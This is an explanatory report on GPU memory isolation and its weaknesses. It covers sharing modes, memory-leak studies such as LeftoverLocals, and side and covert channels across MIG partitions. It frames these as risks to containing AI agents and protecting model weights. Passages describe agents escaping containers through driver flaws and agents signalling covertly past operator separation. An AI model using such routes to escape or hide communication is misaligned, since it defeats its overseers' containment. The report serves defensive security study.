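# GPU memory isolation weaknesses and what they mean for containing AI systems

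## How GPUs are shared and what is meant to keep users apart

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but neural networks need much the same arithmetic, so GPUs now run most AI work. They are expensive, and one program often leaves much of a GPU idle, so operators have a reason to put several users on one chip or server. GPU memory isolation is the hardware and software meant to stop those users from reading or changing each other's data.

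Security researchers have found ways around many of these mechanisms. This matters for AI because companies now let AI agents (models that act through tools, often by writing and running code) work on machines with GPUs, and because models are stored in GPU memory while they run. Tenants are customers or workloads that share hardware but don't trust each other. A containment boundary is the set of barriers meant to stop a program or an AI agent from reading or changing anything outside its own environment. Adding a GPU to a server adds several parts to that boundary, most of them unfamiliar even to people who know ordinary servers well.

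### One request, from the program to the GPU and back

Suppose a program needs the GPU to multiply some numbers stored in host memory, the server's ordinary memory. It first calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which creates a context for it. *Concepts*, a chapter of NVIDIA's partitioning guide, compares a context to a CPU process because a context has its own address space, is scheduled separately on the GPU, and should keep any fault inside it from spreading.

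The GPU driver, the software through which programs use the GPU, creates the context. Part of the driver is a library that runs inside the program. The rest runs inside the operating system's kernel, the core software with full control of the machine. The kernel part allocates GPU memory and sets the rules for which programs may use each piece.

As NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes, the program then copies its data into GPU memory, runs a GPU program on the data, and copies the results back. (Programmers also call a GPU program a kernel, but it is different from the operating system's kernel.) The commands go into a queue that the GPU reads directly. The operating system does not inspect each command, since that would be far too slow. Instead, it controls the work through the memory arrangements it made beforehand. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data from host memory over the PCI Express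 link without help from the main processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA).

The numbers arrive in the GPU's main memory, the largest store on the card, which holds 24 GB on NVIDIA's L4 and 96 GB on its RTX PRO 6000. They then pass through the L2 cache, which serves the whole chip, to the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 132 SMs. Each SM has its own smaller cache, registers that hold the values each thread is currently using, and local memory, a small, fast store that cooperating threads share while a GPU program runs. NVIDIA calls this store "shared memory" and uses "local memory" for something else. The results go back to main memory and then to host memory, where the program reads them.

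By the end of one request, the same value may be stored in host memory, the GPU's main memory, two levels of cache, local memory and registers. No single mechanism protects all of these locations.

### Page tables and the IOMMU

GPU programs refer to main memory by virtual addresses. A memory management unit on the GPU translates each address into a physical location using a page table that the driver has written for that context. If tenant A's table has no entry for a page holding tenant B's data, A's program has no address that leads to that page. Using an address that isn't in the table causes a fault. No program can opt out of this hardware translation.

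This mechanism works well only if the page tables are correct. Anyone who can alter an entry can gain access to another tenant's page, and the entries are written by the driver, a large piece of software that takes requests from every tenant. Page tables also cover only main memory. Registers and local memory belong to whichever GPU program the SM is running and aren't protected by a table, so their contents stay secret only if something wipes them before the next tenant's program starts. In *Architecture*, NVIDIA explains how the GPU divides its time between contexts but doesn't mention what happens to registers or local memory when it switches.

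A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), protects host memory by limiting which parts of it a device such as a GPU may access. Without an IOMMU, a tenant who gained full control of the GPU could use its copy engine to read the host's encryption keys. The IOMMU blocks that transfer if the host has configured the IOMMU's own table strictly. But it normally treats a GPU as one device, so it doesn't protect tenants from each other when their data share the GPU's memory.

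### Five ways to allot a GPU

Operators mainly run workloads in containers or virtual machines. A container is a restricted environment that packages a program but shares the host's operating system kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs virtual machines on a physical server and keeps them separate. A container or virtual machine can have a whole GPU or a share of one.

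| Arrangement | What the tenants have separately | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Address spaces, turns on the SMs | One pool of main memory, caches, the driver |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Address spaces | SMs, caches, memory bandwidth, fatal faults, the driver |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | SMs, main memory, L2 cache banks, memory controllers | The link to the host and, with containers, the driver |
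| vGPU | A reserved block of main memory, a driver in each virtual machine | The manager on the host and, in some modes, SMs and caches |
| Passthrough | The whole GPU | The hypervisor and the server around it |

NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing by default. Work from different contexts cannot run at the same moment, so the GPU alternates between them. Kubernetes, a system for scheduling containers across many machines, can advertise one GPU as several "replicas" and give each to a different pod, its unit of one or more containers. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that replicas have no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* states that time-slicing provides no memory or compute isolation. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* states that time-slicing provides software-level isolation of address spaces,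 performance and errors, though it acknowledges that nothing limits how much memory each job takes.

MPS lets GPU programs from several processes run at the same time, even on the same SM. NVIDIA designed it for cooperating processes, such as the parts of one large simulation. The current edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* states that each client has a fully isolated address space. On chips older than the Volta generation (2017), all clients shared one address space, and NVIDIA warned that a stray write could change another process's data without triggering an error.

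Faults can still spread between clients under MPS. In an example from NVIDIA, four clients share three GPUs, and client A crashes GPU 0. Client B uses GPUs 0 and 1, so the fault spreads to GPU 1, and client C has to exit because it runs there, although it never shared a GPU with A. Only client D, alone on GPU 2, keeps running. MPS also normally serves one Linux user at a time. An administrator can lift that restriction, but NVIDIA advises doing so only where isolation between users "can be safely disregarded", which rules it out for tenants who distrust each other.

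MIG divides the hardware itself. A 40 GB A100 has eight memory slices of 5 GB and seven compute slices, which an administrator combines into up to seven GPU instances. The smallest instance gets an eighth of the memory, an eighth of the L2 cache and a seventh of the SMs. In its *Introduction* to the feature, NVIDIA promises "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system", which it lists as ports on the on-chip crossbar (the switch that links SMs to memory), L2 cache banks, memory controllers and the address buses of the memory chips.

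Administrators can split a MIG GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own SMs but share the parent's memory and engines. MIG's strong isolation applies between GPU instances, so two tenants in compute instances of the same GPU instance are much less isolated than tenants in separate GPU instances, even though both arrangements use MIG.

In *GPU Virtualization with MIG*, Panchal, a practitioner, describes a small test of MPS and MIG that ran video-generating models on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Under MPS, two copies of a model that needs about 58 GB at its peak competed for the same memory; one ran out and failed, and the other finished. Two copies of a smaller model, which peaks at about 33 GB, both finished when each had its own MIG instance. However, two large instances of equal size leave one of the seven compute slices idle, about 14% of the chip's computing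 power, and the larger model did not fit into an arrangement of two instances. Drawbacks like these push operators towards the looser forms of sharing.

Panchal, however, tested whether tenants can starve each other of resources, not whether they can spy on each other. NVIDIA's promises also focus on performance and reliability. The company says separate memory paths give predictable throughput and latency, and it uses fault isolation to mean that one tenant's crash leaves the others running. It is vaguer about secrecy, saying that MIG partitions a GPU "securely" and gives customers "enhanced isolation". A tenant could have perfectly steady performance and still learn something about a neighbour, and researchers have measured signals that cross MIG partitions.

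In NVIDIA's vGPU software, a manager on the hypervisor divides one physical GPU into several virtual ones and attaches each to a virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the product, each vGPU receives a fixed block of the GPU's main memory when it is created and keeps it until the operator destroys the vGPU. The SMs are allocated in one of three modes. In the first, called time-slicing, the virtual machines take turns on them. In the second, each vGPU is backed by a MIG instance with its own SMs, cache and memory bandwidth. The third, available on two recent server cards, lets several virtual machines take turns inside one MIG instance. NVIDIA promises "strong hardware memory and fault isolation" for the first two modes, but it directs multi-tenant customers to the MIG-backed one and suggests time-slicing where strict isolation of computing is unnecessary.

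NVIDIA says that time-slicing provides memory isolation between virtual machines but not between Kubernetes replicas, sometimes on the same chip. The most likely explanation is that "memory isolation" covers two different protections. The first stops tenant A from reading tenant B's memory. Page tables provide this whenever the tenants have separate contexts, as they do in both cases. The second stops A from using up B's memory. A vGPU's reserved block provides this, but a Kubernetes replica has no equivalent. This reading also fits Google's description. However, NVIDIA does not say this explicitly, and an operator who puts unrelated users on Kubernetes replicas has NVIDIA's written warning against relying on any memory isolation.

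Passthrough is the simplest arrangement. The hypervisor gives one virtual machine the entire GPU and sets the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only that machine's share of host memory. Marczykowski-Górecki (2024), in *GPU Security*, examined this set-up on four generations of NVIDIA GPUs and found that it worked on all of them. He still listed attacks to consider, including a guest hanging the whole server or damaging the GPU by switching off its overheating protection. Passthrough also stops tenants from sharing a GPU at the same time, but the card still goes to another customer when one leaves.

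### What clouds offer to strangers

The largest clouds mostly separate customers with virtual machines and, until recently, mostly gave each virtual machine whole GPUs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provisions GPUs in passthrough mode on its G6 machines, according to *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*, and on its newer G7e machines, which have Blackwell chips. In *Amazon EC2 G7e instances*, AWS also says it designed the underlying hardware and firmware so that nobody, including its own staff, can access a customer's AI workloads and data.

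More cloud providers are offering fractions of a GPU. AWS launched its first machines with partitioned GPUs in July 2025, the smallest with one-eighth of an L4 and 3 GB of GPU memory (AWS, *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). In March 2026, Google announced a preview of machines with a half, a quarter or an eighth of an RTX PRO 6000, again through vGPU (Lohmeyer, *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, 2026).

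Microsoft started earlier, first offering partitioned GPUs on its Azure cloud in 2019. It relies on SR-IOV, a standard that makes one physical device appear to the host as several, so that the hypervisor can assign each to a different virtual machine. Microsoft describes the result as a strong, hardware-backed security boundary in *Choose the right size for your workload with NVads A10 v5*. That is a more direct claim about security than most in this field. Microsoft has since announced machines with a half or a quarter of an RTX PRO 6000.

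These companies also offer time-slicing and MPS, but as options within a customer's own cluster, where the workloads sharing a GPU usually belong to one organisation. Smaller providers have been less careful. The security firm Wiz studied AI service providers, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and found that they tend to run models and training jobs as containers in shared environments, with several customers' applications on the same GPU. So although the largest cloud providers isolate GPU tenants with virtual machines, services that run models on a customer's behalf can't be assumed to do the same.

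### Where the driver runs

The difference between containers and virtual machines matters more with a GPU than without one. A container uses the host's operating system kernel. When an operator gives it access to a GPU, the container receives the driver's libraries, but the kernel part of the driver stays in the host kernel. Every request to allocate memory or create a context goes from the container to that host driver, which has full control of the machine and serves every other container on it. If the driver has a serious enough flaw, an attacker in one container can take control of the host by sending a malformed request.

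Google's GKE Sandbox, a hardened kind of container, can use gVisor, a program that re-implements the Linux kernel's interface outside the kernel so that most of a container's requests never reach the real kernel. GPU work still has to reach the real driver. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation states that the sandbox still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel but does not mitigate every flaw in NVIDIA's driver. Google also recommends against combining the sandbox with time-slicing, because the GPU is not fully isolated between pods.

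In a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU, both parts of the driver run inside the guest. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw there gains control of the guest's kernel, which the tenant often controls already. To reach anything outside the guest, the attacker needs another failure in the hypervisor, the IOMMU, or the GPU's hardware or firmware.

A vGPU lies between these cases. NVIDIA describes the driver inside the guest as giving direct access to the GPU, as with passthrough. But the vGPU manager runs on the host and manages several guests at once, so complex NVIDIA software is again on the host side of the boundary. As the large clouds move from passthrough to fractional GPUs, customers save money but must trust that software again.

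### What can be lost, and how

The first of two assets at stake for AI is the environment around an AI agent: the files, credentials, network connections and neighbouring programs that its operator did not intend it to touch. Google Cloud now lists AI agents that generate and execute code, "often without supervision", among the untrusted workloads for which it built its sandbox, along with code that a web host's customers upload. It says that malicious code that escapes a container may crash the host, take another tenant's data from memory or disk, or reach other cloud services.

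The other asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. They must be in GPU memory for the model to work. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs in Cloud* that current models have tens to hundreds of billions of these numbers, and that the GPU reads all of them for each token, or fragment of text, it generates. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion of them takes up 140 GB, more than a single RTX PRO 6000 can hold. GPU memory also holds the users' side of the conversation, and the intermediate results for a long exchange can take up tens of gigabytes per session.

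An agent's operator worries about what is inside the boundary getting out, while the owner of model weights worries about outsiders getting in, and those outsiders may include whoever runs the machine. Confidential computing addresses that last case by using hardware encryption and checks to protect a workload even from the machine's operator. However, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out that the GPU's version works only together with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

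Boundaries between tenants fail in four ways, named separately here because a defence against one may not stop another. Reading means that a tenant obtains another's data, such as numbers left in local memory by the previous GPU program. This is the most direct threat to model weights. Changing means that a tenant alters data it should not be able to touch. A changed weight can make a model give wrong answers, and a changed page-table entry can give the tenant access to everything else.

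Signalling between tenants involves no forbidden memory access, so page tables do not prevent it. If one tenant's work measurably slows another's, the delay carries information. A side channel is a signal that the victim leaks unintentionally, and a neighbour might use it to infer which model is running or how long a prompt is. A covert channel is a signal that two parties on either side of a boundary use cooperatively, and two agents could communicate through one even though their operator meant to keep them apart.

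Escaping means that a program gains control of something outside its environment, typically the host. It is the most serious of the four failures because a program that controls the host can usually read and change whatever runs on it. It also depends least on the GPU's memory hardware. A program in a container may take over the host through the driver even while the container's MIG partition works as intended.

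## Laboratory tests for data left behind in GPU memory

Freeing a region of GPU memory makes it available to other programs but does not erase it. The old data stays there until something overwrites it. When tenant A frees a region and tenant B receives it next, B will see A's data if it reads the region before writing to it. Page tables can't prevent this, because the region now belongs to B.

The obvious fix is to fill each region with zeros before its next user gets it. Operating systems already do this for host memory. According to *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), an operating system may delay the wiping, but it guarantees that a new process will read zeros from memory it hasn't yet written to. GPUs came with no such guarantee. Wiping takes time, and GPUs are sold on their speed. A GPU's main memory is reassigned only when programs request or free it, but its local memory and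 registers can be reassigned every time one GPU program ends and another starts, so they would need wiping far more often.

To test whether GPU memory is cleared between programs, researchers have one program write a recognisable value and a second program look for it. This doesn't require knowing how the chip works inside.

### The studies of the 2010s

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) reports such tests on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a GeForce GT 640 for consumers. One process recovered everything another had written to local memory, in the original order, as long as the process that wrote it was still running. NVIDIA's software cleared local memory only when a process exited. In main memory, by contrast, data survived the exit of the process that wrote it, and a new process that asked for the same amount of memory could recover all of it.

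The researchers also found a worse flaw, on the GT 640 only. When a GPU program needs more registers than are available, the excess data goes into the GPU's main memory. On this card, it could go into memory that another process was still using, so an attacker could read data in use as well as data left behind. The researchers then tried to change the victim's data the same way. The victim computed 4,096 hashes (short fingerprints of a text) in each of 1,000 runs, and every hash was correct, so the flaw seemed to let an attacker read data but not change it.

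The team attacked a published GPU version of AES, a standard encryption method. On average, 30% of attempts on the GT 640 and 12% on the Tesla recovered either the whole original text or part of the encryption key. The attacking program recognised this data by comparing it with a text and key that the researchers already knew, so the percentages measure how often the data survived. An attacker without that knowledge would have to identify the key some other way. Di Pietro and colleagues argued that this was feasible, since a good key looks more random than most of the data around it in memory.

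The researchers also tested wiping memory as a fix. Wiping local memory added an average of 1.66 milliseconds on the GT 640 and 0.27 on the Tesla, which they considered negligible. The time needed to wipe main memory grew in proportion to the amount wiped, and they didn't consider it negligible. They recommended putting the wipe in the driver or the hardware, because application programmers often don't control the GPU code that their software runs.

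Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs allocated their main memory without clearing it first, and they used the leftover data to work out which web pages a victim had viewed. Maurice and colleagues studied the same problem for GPUs in virtual machines, and *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) covers virtualised systems as a separate setting for leaks. Leaks in virtualised systems are a concern even with passthrough, because cards pass from one customer to the next.

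### LeftoverLocals

The best-known test of this kind is *LeftoverLocals*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published on 16 January 2024. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2023-4969, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The researchers returned to local memory, this time testing GPUs from several vendors besides NVIDIA.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested for leaks with two programs. The writer filled local memory with a known value, and the listener repeatedly read local memory without writing to it first. If the listener reliably found the writer's value, the device leaked. The researchers built versions for OpenCL, Vulkan and Metal, three common interfaces for programming GPUs, so that they could test phones, tablets, laptops and desktop cards. *LeftoverLocals*, the paper version of their disclosure, lists 14 devices from seven makers, although its text gives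 the number of devices as 11.

| Maker | Devices the team tested | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT cards, Ryzen 7 5700G processor | Leaked | An optional protective mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (third generation), MacBook Air with M2 chip | Leaked | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips and on some older devices |
| Qualcomm | Two phones, with Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 chips | Leaked | A firmware patch for some devices |
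| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Only zeros, but Google found leaks on other Imagination GPUs | A fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
| Arm | Two Pixel phones and a Galaxy tablet | Unexplained values, but never the writer's | Reviewed the values and ruled out a leak |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 card | Only zeros | Confirmed that its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | One small desktop computer | Only zeros | None |

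A clean result on one device does not show that a vendor's other GPUs are safe. The team's phone with an Imagination GPU passed, but the researchers learned two days before publication that other Imagination GPUs failed. For NVIDIA, whose chips run most AI work in data centres, the evidence is a test of one consumer card and the company's own assurance. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, also reported that no leak had been observed on NVIDIA devices, but it was relying on the same tests. Still, the NVIDIA card returned only zeros, which is a clear change from 2013, and Trail of Bits suggests that the earlier studies may be part of the reason.

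AMD's list of fixes covers its Instinct accelerators, including the MI300X, which compete with NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The team had tested only AMD's consumer products, so the flaw also affected hardware it had not tested.

### Recovering a chatbot's answer

Recovering a known test value proves that memory leaks, but not that an attacker would learn anything useful. The team therefore tried to read another user's conversation with a language model. The victim chatted with WizardLM, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, using the open-source program llama.cpp on a Radeon RX 7900 XT.

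That card has 84 compute units (AMD's equivalent of SMs), each with 64 KB of local memory. The listener could copy all of this memory, about 5.5 MB, each time it ran. The GPU runs the main calculation for each of the model's 33 layers as a separate GPU program. It switches between users when a GPU program ends, so the listener could run after every layer. Copying 5.5 MB after each of the 33 layers gives about 181 MB, the amount that Trail of Bits reports for one query. But one pass through all 33 layers produces only one token, so a longer answer gives the listener more chances to copy data.

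About half of the data the listener collected was model weights, roughly 80 MB across the 33 layers. This is less than 2% of the whole model, which takes up more than 4 GB at about five bits per weight. It is far too little to copy the model, but enough to identify which public model the victim is using, and the attacker can then download it.

The attacker recovered the model's answer from its last layer, which multiplies a 32,001 by 4,096 table of weights by a list of 4,096 numbers to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The table is too big for local memory, but the list fits, so the listener could copy all of it. The attacker can then multiply the stolen list by the table from the downloaded model and get the same token as the victim. This works only if the attacker can get the model's weights from somewhere else, so a list stolen from a company's secret model would reveal very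 little by itself.

The recovered text was readable but imperfect. Tokens went missing or appeared twice when the listener ran at the wrong moment, and sometimes a similar word replaced the right one. In the published example, the listener wrongly produced "Facebook" in a text that named other technology companies. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the precision as high but give no error rate.

They also changed the victim's software, llama.cpp. Its routine for the last step stored data in a less convenient form, so they replaced it with their own, which follows common advice for fast GPU code. They say a more complicated method would work on the original routine. That is plausible, but their demonstration doesn't cover unmodified llama.cpp.

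### Who could use the flaw

The attacker's code must be running on the same machine and using the GPU while the victim does. The only permission it needs is to run GPU programs, which most systems give to any application. The team saw leaks on Linux servers with several users, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers, which have no control over what one GPU program leaves behind for the next.

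WebGPU, the interface websites use to run GPU programs, sets local memory to zero before a program runs, and the team's listener found only zeros through it, even on devices that leaked otherwise. On phones, an app in the background generally couldn't use the GPU, so a spying app had to share the screen with its victim or swap places with it quickly.

Trail of Bits thought many cloud systems were probably safe, though it had no conclusive evidence. One reason was that large providers were unlikely to rent out shared GPUs. That reason is weaker now that AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer or have announced fractions of a GPU. The other reason was that NVIDIA's vGPU software physically partitions the chip. This is true of vGPUs backed by MIG, but time-sliced vGPUs take turns using the same local memory, so their protection depends on wiping it between turns. NVIDIA's GPUs do seem to wipe local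 memory between turns, but no partition protects the data if the wipe fails.

### Fixes and their cost

A programmer can protect a GPU program by having it overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. This is hard in practice because the code that needs this step is often deep inside mathematical libraries. The compiler (the software that translates source code for the chip) may also delete the step, since nothing later in the program uses the zeros.

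Clearing local memory in the driver is better, but the driver must not let another program run between the main program and the wipe. Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs when the team ran its tests, but an RX 7900 XT with Mesa still leaked data. Mesa cleared the memory by launching a separate GPU program after the main one, and another user's program could run in between.

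AMD added an operating mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them, as described in its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* adds that the driver's cleaning program also clears local memory. Since only one process uses the GPU at a time, another tenant's program should no longer be able to run before the wipe.

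The mode is off unless an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down systems that would otherwise run several processes at once, by an amount related to the number of processes. Clearing the memory adds a smaller delay. AMD gives no percentages, but four small jobs that each need a quarter of the GPU could normally run side by side, and the mode makes them take turns, so in the worst case the batch takes about four times as long. The slowdown is therefore greatest on GPUs with many tenants, where the mode is most needed, and an operator who shares GPUs to save money has a reason to leave it off.

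AMD released its fixes over more than a year. A driver update to protect virtual machines from each other on the MI300X came out in May 2024. The equivalent for the older MI210 followed in June 2025, as did Windows drivers for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card from the chatbot demonstration. When AMD last revised its notice, in July 2025, it was aiming to release fixes for the RX 5000 and 6000 series in October. For four server cards, including the V620 and V710, AMD told customers to contact their AMD representative.

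Apple first replied to the researchers three days before publication. It confirmed fixes for the A17 and M3 chips but did not tell them which other devices it had patched. When they retested some devices in January 2024, the iPad Air no longer leaked data, but the M2 MacBook Air did. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024), a talk at a security conference later that year, still listed the M2 as unpatched. Qualcomm's patch reached only some devices at first, and other manufacturers have to pass such updates on to phone owners.

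### Registers leak too

In the same month, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024), in *Whispering Pixels*, reported a similar flaw in registers. They tested a MacBook Air with an M1 chip, an iPhone X, a Samsung Galaxy A52 with a Qualcomm GPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070. All four let a new GPU program read values that an earlier one had left in registers. NVIDIA had passed the LeftoverLocals test, so a GPU maker that clears one kind of memory may not clear the others.

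How much leaked depended on the chip. On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, any register could still hold old contents, including the intermediate results of a calculation. The NVIDIA card exposed only values that the earlier program had written out to memory. This limit does little to protect neural networks. The two AI frameworks the team examined, PyTorch and tinygrad, run each layer as a separate GPU program, so every layer has to write its results to memory for the next layer to use.

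The team used this to recover text from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the NVIDIA GPU. GPT-2 first turns each token into a fixed list of 768 numbers and adds another fixed list for the token's position. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible results. An attacker who has the model can calculate them in advance and compare them with the leaked data. Each token took 22.5 seconds to identify on a desktop computer, and Pustelnik and colleagues found no wrong or missing tokens in their tests. LeftoverLocals recovered a model's answer from its last layer, whereas this method works on the first layer, so it can also expose the user's prompt.

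They argue that larger models would be just as exposed, because all of them begin by turning tokens into numbers in a similar way. However, they tested only GPT-2, and as with LeftoverLocals, the attacker needs a copy of the model. The register attack also takes more skill, because ordinary compilers don't produce code that reads a register before setting it, so the attacker has to alter the compiled program by hand. The browsers the team checked set registers to zero before use.

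Old register contents can also serve as a covert channel, with one program leaving a message for another. At best, the team sent 413 megabits per second on an Apple GPU, 241 on the NVIDIA card and 19 on the Qualcomm one. Most earlier covert channels on GPUs had managed a few megabits per second or less because they relied on small differences in timing. The team measured these rates with a cooperating sender on an otherwise idle machine, so a spy who has to pick out a victim's data from everything else would recover data more slowly.

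Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm reproduced the flaw and told the researchers they were working on fixes. The most direct fix is for the GPU's firmware, its built-in control software, to clear registers when it assigns them to a new program. Only the GPU maker can supply this fix, since GPUs typically won't run firmware that the maker hasn't signed.

The team didn't test AMD's GPUs, but AMD published its own notice, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, in August 2024 under CVE-2024-21969. AMD offers the same optional mode as it did for LeftoverLocals, with the same drawback. It was still adding fixes in February 2026, two years after the paper, mostly for processors in embedded devices such as industrial equipment.

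### Newer cases

Researchers have also found a more recent leak in main memory, where the early studies began. In February 2025, AMD acknowledged in *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* that its Linux drivers could let one process read what another had left in the GPU's main memory (CVE-2024-36353). Lee and colleagues had reported the same kind of flaw on AMD GPUs eleven years earlier. Some of the LeftoverLocals researchers found the new flaw, and a separate pair of researchers also reported it. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel contains the fix. AMD lists its Instinct accelerators as unaffected and doesn't believe the flaw affects products that use ROCm, its software for GPU computing, so the risk was mainly to desktops, laptops and embedded devices.

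A case from May 2026 is more worrying for clouds because it concerns the barrier between virtual machines, which they rely on to separate customers. In the team's tests, LeftoverLocals had crossed only the weaker boundaries between processes and between containers. According to stack.watch's *AMD GPU Firmware Improper Cleanup of Shared Register Resources* (2026), AMD's GPU firmware failed to clean up some shared registers properly, which might have let an attacker in one virtual machine access shared registers from another (CVE-2026-0427). The attacker would need administrator rights inside their own virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have.

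These notices show which flaws AMD accepts and which updates it has released, but an outsider would have to run the writer and listener programs again to find out whether a given update works. Each result also holds only for one device with one version of its software. The same iPad Air model leaked data in 2023 and passed in January 2024, with no change to its hardware.

Nobody knows how often attackers have used these techniques. Reading memory before writing to it is a programming error, but GPUs neither check for it nor log it, and Trail of Bits found that a listener could run constantly with almost no visible slowdown. The vulnerability listing *CVE-2024-36353* includes an exploitation rating of "none" from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. That rating is weak evidence of safety, because the victim of a successful theft would have had nothing to report.

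## Measurements of leakage between GPU partitions and linked GPUs

Two tenants in separate MIG instances don't share local memory or registers, so neither can read data the other left there. They still share parts of the chip and the server that MIG doesn't fully divide. Since 2023, researchers have measured signals crossing between MIG instances through at least five of these parts, and other signals between separate GPUs in one server.

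### How contention becomes a signal

When one tenant uses shared hardware heavily, the other's requests to it slow down. A spy can measure this slowdown by constantly using the same hardware and timing its own requests.

A link between two GPUs carries a limited amount of data per second. If a copy that normally takes 10 milliseconds takes 20, another program is probably copying data over the link too. A cache holds a limited number of entries. A spy program can fill part of it with its own entries, wait, and look them up again. A slow lookup suggests that another program's data pushed the spy's entry out.

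In a covert channel, the sender uses the shared part heavily to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0, while the receiver watches for delays. A side channel takes more preparation because the victim doesn't cooperate. The spy first runs candidate programs itself and records the pattern of delays each one causes. It uses these recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. It then records the delays the victim causes and has the classifier pick the closest match.

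The accuracy figures from such tests therefore apply only to a closed list of candidates. A classifier trained on 20 language models will output one of the 20 even if the victim is running a different one. If the victim is running one of the 20, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. Some teams report an F1 score, which penalises both false matches and missed ones. This score is usually close to accuracy when every candidate appears equally often, as in most of these tests.

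### The address-translation cache

In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) reported what they believe was the first attack of this kind on MIG. They examined the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which is missing from NVIDIA's list of what MIG divides.

A GPU needs several steps to look up an address in its page tables, so it keeps recent translations in TLBs. The chips in the study have three levels of TLB. Each TLB in the first two levels serves only a small group of SMs, so it belongs to one MIG instance. The last level serves every SM on the chip, and MIG did not divide it. On an A30, a data-centre GPU, a memory access took less than 850 clock cycles if a TLB held the translation and more than 1,250 if none did, a difference large enough to carry a clear signal.

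The team built a covert channel between two MIG instances on an A30 in its laboratory, then repeated the test on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances of A100s. The researchers opened several accounts and got three of their own tenants onto one A100, where the channel worked without any adjustment.

The channel was also unusually free of noise. Each instance's own TLBs can cover 64 GB of memory, more than any instance on those chips has, so an ordinary program rarely needs the last-level TLB once it is running. A third tenant training an image-recognition model had no visible effect on the channel. When the sender's own instance was training a model at the same time, the channel lost about a fifth of its speed.

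For the same reason, the last-level TLB gives a spy little information about a victim that has already started up. Zhang and colleagues could still tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using from the first 30 seconds of a training run. Their classifier was correct on all 600 recordings. They call this result preliminary, and it reveals only the framework, which many customers install unchanged from a public package.

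They also built a defence that runs a monitor in a spare MIG instance and floods the TLB with requests when it detects suspicious activity. The defence disrupted the covert channel without slowing other tenants, but the operator can't rent out the instance the monitor occupies.

### The PCI Express link

*Veiled Pathways*, a 2024 paper by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, looked at the parts of a GPU outside its computing cores. They split an A100 into seven MIG instances and timed copies from host memory into one of them. The copy time rose roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once. MIG gives each instance its own copy engine, but all the engines share one PCI Express link.

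A spy can learn something from this link only if the victim uses it often. In the team's test, the victim ran language models with some of their weights in host memory and moved them to the GPU as needed, as people do when a model is too big for the GPU. The spy identified, with 93.75% accuracy, which of 12 models was running. The models, such as BERT and GPT-2, were small by current standards. A model that fits in its instance's memory makes little use of the link after loading, so this spy would learn much less about it.

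*Veiled Pathways* describes several other channels but demonstrates them only under MPS, which offers much weaker isolation. One uses the memory clock speed, which on an RTX 3080, a consumer card, rises from 405 to 9,251 megahertz when a program runs and falls back some time after it ends. One program can send data to another by varying how long the clock stays high, at about half a bit per second.

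Other channels use the engines that process video and images. NVIDIA's monitoring interface shows any user how busy these engines are, and an attacker used the video decoder readings to identify which of 40 websites someone was visiting with 89% accuracy. MIG gives each instance its own share of the media engines, so these results aren't evidence of a breach of MIG.

### Memory barriers and the L2 cache

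MIG does divide the L2 cache, and NVIDIA says this prevents tenants from interfering with each other there. Gu, Levine and colleagues tested this on an H100 in *Behind Bars*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Reads and writes in one instance never pushed data out of another instance's cache. The one exception to this separation was that the GPU emptied every instance's L2 cache whenever any program closed its context, but that happens too rarely to tell a spy much.

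The leak came from memory barriers, which are instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, so that threads see changes in the right order. The team found that a barrier in one instance also affected the L2 caches of all the others, where it slowed one type of read by less than 1%, but consistently enough for a spy to detect.

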